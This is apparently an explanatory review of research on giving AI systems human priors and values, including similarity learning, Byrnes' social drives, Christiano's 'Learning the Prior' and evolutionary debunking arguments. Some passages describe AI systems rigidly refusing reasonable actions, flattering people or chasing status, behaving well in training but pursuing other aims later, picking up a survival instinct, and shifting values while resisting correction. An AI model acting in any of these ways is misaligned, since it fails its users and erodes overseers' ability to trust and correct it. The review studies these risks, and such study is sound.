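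The researchers also don't claim that children learn in these two stages. They suggest that a study of development could instead distil plausible innate priors into a network and then train it on video from cameras that children wear.

Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths had earlier distilled a prior for language into a neural network. They drew artificial languages from a Bayesian model and adjusted the network's starting weights until it could learn each new language from a few examples. The network then learned simple formal languages from about as little data as the Bayesian model needed, and it took minutes at most, while the Bayesian model could take days. It could also learn from millions of words of English spoken to children, which was more than the Bayesian model could handle. On that text it did only slightly better than an ordinary network, as one would expect if plentiful data reduce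 the influence of a prior.

### Descriptions, programs and similarity judgements

Researchers can also pass on a prior that nobody has managed to write down. In 2022 Sreejan Kumar and colleagues had people and artificial agents uncover hidden patterns on a grid, one square at a time. Some patterns came from people's expectations of what such patterns look like. Others had similar local statistics but lacked the lines, symmetries and other regularities that people tend to notice. People did better on the first kind, while ordinary agents did better on the second.

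The researchers then trained agents to do the main task and also reproduce a network's encoding of people's written descriptions of the patterns. These agents behaved more like people and did better on the human patterns. Short computer programs for drawing the patterns had a similar effect, but only if they were built from reusable routines. Artificial descriptions that listed what was in the grid helped less. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the abstractions people choose when they describe something. This supports the view that a network can learn some human priors from text, at least for patterns that people can put into words.

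Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues applied a similar idea to large vision models in 2025. Their raw material was a collection of millions of human judgements about which of three pictured objects is the odd one out. The judgements covered only a few thousand pictures, so a large model that trained on them directly could memorise them and lose other abilities. The researchers took a less direct route:

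1. They left a pretrained vision model's weights alone and trained a small addition to it on the human judgements.
2. They used this adjusted model, the teacher, to produce odd-one-out judgements for a much larger set of pictures.
3. They fine-tuned other vision models to organise pictures as the teacher did.

The fine-tuned models agreed better with new human judgements about both fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, and broad ones, such as between animals and vehicles. They also learned new categories from fewer examples and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of picture. That last result matters most here, because a superficial match would probably not help outside the training cases. But the method copies which things people find alike, and people who agree on that can still want very different things.

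### Does a shared sense of similarity help with values?

A human sense of similarity could still help a system find out what people want. In Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, the measure of interest is representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar and different. The learner they analyse predicts the value of a new action from its similarity to actions that people have already rated. After a single rating, the prediction is

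v(new) = k(new, old) × v(old)

where v is an action's value and k is the similarity between the two actions, with 1 for identical ones. Suppose a household robot receives a score of −10 for stealing sweets. If it gives stealing a bicycle a similarity of 0.8 and buying sweets a similarity of 0.1, it predicts −8 for the theft and −1 for the purchase. A robot that groups actions by the object involved might have these similarities the other way round. It would then avoid the sweet shop and take the bicycle, although it had learned its one lesson perfectly.

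To test this, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. The researchers then took similarity scores from various language models and gave each set to a simple learning program that could not change them. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to people's average moral rating of that action. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

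The closer a language model's similarities were to people's, the better the actions the program chose in both phases, and the fewer immoral actions it took while learning. This held for most of ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. The exception was difficulty, where human-like similarities gave no reliable benefit on new actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much between people. A human prior is useful for learning human values because it suits that problem. When the researchers instead rewarded the program for the number of characters in a description, similarity in length worked better than human similarity.

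In a comparison between language models, the more human-like ones may have been better for some other reason. Simulations in which the researchers scrambled a program's similarities are stronger evidence, and they gave the same result. Below a certain level of agreement with humans, the program did worse than one that used no similarities. The experiments were far simpler than ordinary life. They used 50 actions with one number for each, and all the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. The program also received its rewards from human ratings, so the study shows how a system could learn values faster and more safely, but not what would make it act on them without those rewards.

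Training models on people's reasons as well as their ratings may help. In 2025 Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral found that language models applied rules more rigidly than people do. A model with a limit of $10 for a bag of flour might refuse to pay $10.01, when most people would buy it. Instructing the models to use an ethical framework didn't solve the problem. Fine-tuning them on people's decisions and explanations worked much better and carried over to new situations, while fine-tuning on decisions alone was less effective. An explanation can show which rule a person followed when several rules would lead to the same decision.

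### Could a machine have social drives?

The methods described so far have had some success on the tasks their makers chose, but for motivation there are mainly proposals. *Human inductive biases*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that this whole area has about four full-time researchers. The stated hope is that if we understood how humans learn trust and honesty, future AI systems might learn them too.

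Byrnes has one of the most developed proposals. He wants researchers to identify which circuits in the brain's steering part make people care about one another, then build counterparts into future systems that learn as brains do. In 2025 he described two such drives. One makes it rewarding when a person we care about seems happy, and the other makes it rewarding when people think well of us. He doesn't expect a loving family to be enough to make such a system care about people without these drives, so developers would build them in first and then supply suitable experience.

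People would trust such a system because they knew how its motives arose, even if they didn't know exactly what it wanted. Byrnes contrasts this with the more usual plan of choosing a goal, such as obeying instructions, and training a system to pursue it. Humans show that social drives can produce kindness at least some of the time, but there is no example in nature of a powerful agent that reliably pursues a goal its designers chose. He recommends work on both plans because nobody knows whether either is feasible.

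Byrnes doesn't expect the machine to be like a human in every respect, so developers couldn't assume that everything we know about people applies to it. Neuroscientists may identify only some of the circuits, and the machine would probably lack a human body and childhood. Developers would therefore need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and nobody has one yet.

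Raising a machine through contact with people could also slow its training. A machine that ran 1,000 times as fast as a person could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of conversation with people, that alone would take 30 weeks, and a competitor who skipped the conversations would finish far sooner. Different copies could talk to different people at the same time, which would reduce the delay. Byrnes also speculates that a machine might learn mostly by watching videos, labelled to show which people it should admire.

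Even a correctly copied drive could have unwelcome effects. Someone who wants to be well thought of may keep promises, but may also flatter people or chase status. An AI system with the same drive and millions of users would have many more opportunities to flatter and chase status.

### Using human priors without installing them

In *Learning the Prior* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed leaving the network's prior as it is and giving the human prior a different job. Suppose ecologists have labelled 10,000 summer photographs of birds and want a network to identify birds in winter. If they train it on the summer photographs alone, its own prior determines how it treats the winter ones. Christiano's method would go roughly as follows:

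1. A program searches for a text z, something like a field guide, that helps people to label the summer photographs correctly.
2. People judge how plausible each candidate guide is.
3. The program selects the guide with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z). Here P(z) is the plausibility that people give the guide, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people using it give to the correct label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ.
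4. People use this guide to label a random sample of winter photographs.
5. The network trains on those labels, then identifies the birds in the remaining winter photographs.

Suppose one guide identifies ptarmigans by their feathered feet and another by the brown ground behind them. The feet are often hidden, so the second guide might fit the summer labels 20 times better. If people consider the first guide a million times more plausible beforehand, they will still favour it by 50,000 to 1 after seeing the labels. People who use the first guide will recognise a ptarmigan on snow, and the network will learn from their labels.

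The safety argument is that the network never has to generalise to an unfamiliar kind of case. People have labelled a random sample of the cases it will meet, so they can also measure its error rate on a random sample. This would remove an opportunity for a network to give the right answers in training and then pursue something else in new circumstances. People would use their own priors for the risky generalisation, from summer to winter.

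The method is still a proposal, and its hardest step is finding the guide, z. For a difficult subject, z might have to contain more than anybody could read. Christiano suggested that a second network could stand in for z while AI assistants helped people examine parts of it, but people would have to trust both the network and the assistants. Random tests can miss a rare disaster. The method would also pass on human mistakes, since people sometimes find a false explanation much more plausible than the true one.

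### Would copying people make a machine safe?

Human priors do not ensure good behaviour, since people have them and still wage wars and keep slaves. Mineault and colleagues raise this objection to their own programme of basing safe AI on the brain. They accept that a straightforward copy would reproduce human favouritism and bias along with human strengths. Copying an admirable person such as Gandhi would not guarantee a good result either, because the copy would have different experiences, and even identical twins can lead very different lives.

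Their answer is to copy selectively, keeping the robustness of human perception, the capacity to cooperate and the ability to understand other minds, while leaving out the known faults. This is easiest to defend for perception, because seeing shapes as people do does not give a machine goals. It is harder to defend for social abilities, because understanding other minds is as useful for swindling people as for caring for them.

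Selective copying also assumes that the good parts can be separated from the bad. Byrnes thinks they can in at least one case, because he believes the circuits that produce compassion differ from those that produce pleasure in other people's misfortunes. Developers could then strengthen the first and weaken or remove the second. But he expects side effects, and allows that some kind and unkind drives may be inseparable. His worry seems reasonable, since many mammals become more aggressive towards intruders while caring for young.

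Much of what restrains people is also external. They depend on others for food and company, they can go to prison, and they grow old. A machine with a human appetite for status might face none of these limits, so a motive that is tolerable in a person could be dangerous in the machine. Competition could increase the danger, because a ruthless machine might earn its owner more than a generous one. The human record is therefore a reason not to copy people wholesale, but it doesn't show that a machine with no human priors would be safer.

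### Does evolution discredit some human values?

Selective copying requires deciding which values to keep. Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that the origin of our values bears on this decision. An evolutionary debunking argument holds that natural selection gave people certain moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true.

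They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose Hana believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave her a pill designed to produce this belief. One species of baobab does in fact grow there, but Hana no longer has a good reason to think so. Bayes' rule expresses the same point through the ratio

P(belief arises | claim is true) / P(belief arises | claim is false)

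The pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, so the ratio is 1, and her holding the belief is no evidence for it. A debunker thinks the same about the feeling that strangers matter less than relatives, for example.

Some philosophers aim such arguments at all moral beliefs, others at particular ones. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for self-interest but not for impartial concern for everyone. François Jaquet targets the belief that humans matter more than other animals. If such arguments succeed, developers might drop some evolved values or give them less weight. Being less sure of their own moral views, they might also have to consider ones they had dismissed. Designing a machine to follow people's preferences would not avoid the issue, since people may prefer that it take the evolutionary evidence into account.

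Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. One reply is that they might discredit everything we believe, including the theory of evolution, because our eyes and our powers of reasoning also evolved. A debunker can answer that an animal that misjudged the distance to a cliff would die, but it is much less clear how true moral beliefs would have helped anyone survive. Another reply is that moral truth depends on human attitudes, so evolution could not have led us away from it. This offers only partial protection, because on many versions of that view, a belief's origin still counts against it if people would give up the belief after reflecting on that origin.

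The arguments could matter for safety even if they are unsound, because a capable AI system might encounter them and change its values. A system that never encountered one in training might do so after release. A system that had learned to reject favouritism towards our own species might go on to reject loyalty to friends and family. But training a very capable system to ignore every such argument would probably not work, and some of the arguments may be right. Dale and Saad would rather have systems that change their values too little than too much, and that accept correction, because a mistaken change could be catastrophic, while people could make a missed change later.

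Dale and Saad sketch a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that could act only if most or all of them agreed. As a toy version, they suggest giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories, showing them a debunking argument, and asking them to vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The vote would give little protection if a flaw from the copies' shared training led all three to the same mistake. Different instructions may not make the copies independent enough, so models with different training data would be a better test. The scheme also assumes that inaction is the safer choice, which Dale and Saad admit isn't true when a car is travelling along a motorway.

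### Evolutionary psychology as a definition of human values

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He proposes defining "human values" as the preferences evolution gave people in general, including the moral intuitions that let them live in groups. A system meant to serve human values could then take its definition from evolutionary psychology and study people to fill in the details.

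Dearnaley's proposal responds to Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Dearnaley thinks that idea is too vague to start a research programme. Under his own plan, the machine would know human priors thoroughly but wouldn't share them or have human drives. He compares the machine to a beaver's dam, which serves the beaver and has no interests of its own, and he counts any survival instinct that a model picks up from human text as a fault to remove.

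In his account, evolved intuitions rank some outcomes and leave others unranked. Suppose they put human extinction below both a society with more personal freedom and one with more cohesion, but don't rank the two societies. A machine would respect these intuitions if it scored extinction 0, the freer society 6 and the more cohesive one 5, or if it swapped the last two scores. It would violate them if it gave extinction the highest score.

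Readers of the proposal objected that evolved values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, and that people's values conflict. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only what nearly everyone shares, which could include the ways people's values depend on their conditions. For instance, if growing up in danger reliably made people value cohesion more, that tendency would be part of human values. On tribal loyalty, he argued that people can reflect on old instincts and recognise when they have become harmful, as hostility between groups has in a world with nuclear weapons.

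That answer relies heavily on reflection. Dearnaley accepts this where evolved preferences now harm us, such as the taste for sugar and fat, and there he falls back on something close to Yudkowsky's idea. The definition also can't establish that a widely shared preference is good, which is the debunkers' complaint. Dearnaley avoids a direct clash with them by making no claim about moral truth. He takes the view of an engineer whose customers are all of humanity, and asks only what they want.

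Dearnaley concludes from this that people should give no moral weight to a properly aligned machine, because evolution did not produce it and it would not want any. Some readers rejected this conclusion, and one replied that suffering matters regardless of what produced the sufferer. If enough people share that intuition, a definition of human values that relies on shared intuitions has to include it.

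Building in human priors is also difficult in practice because, as Dearnaley admits, much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that nobody has tested properly. He expects AI systems would have to do most of the research. An AI system that consulted the field in 2010 might have concluded that babies are born preferring those who help others, a claim the ManyBabies study later undermined.
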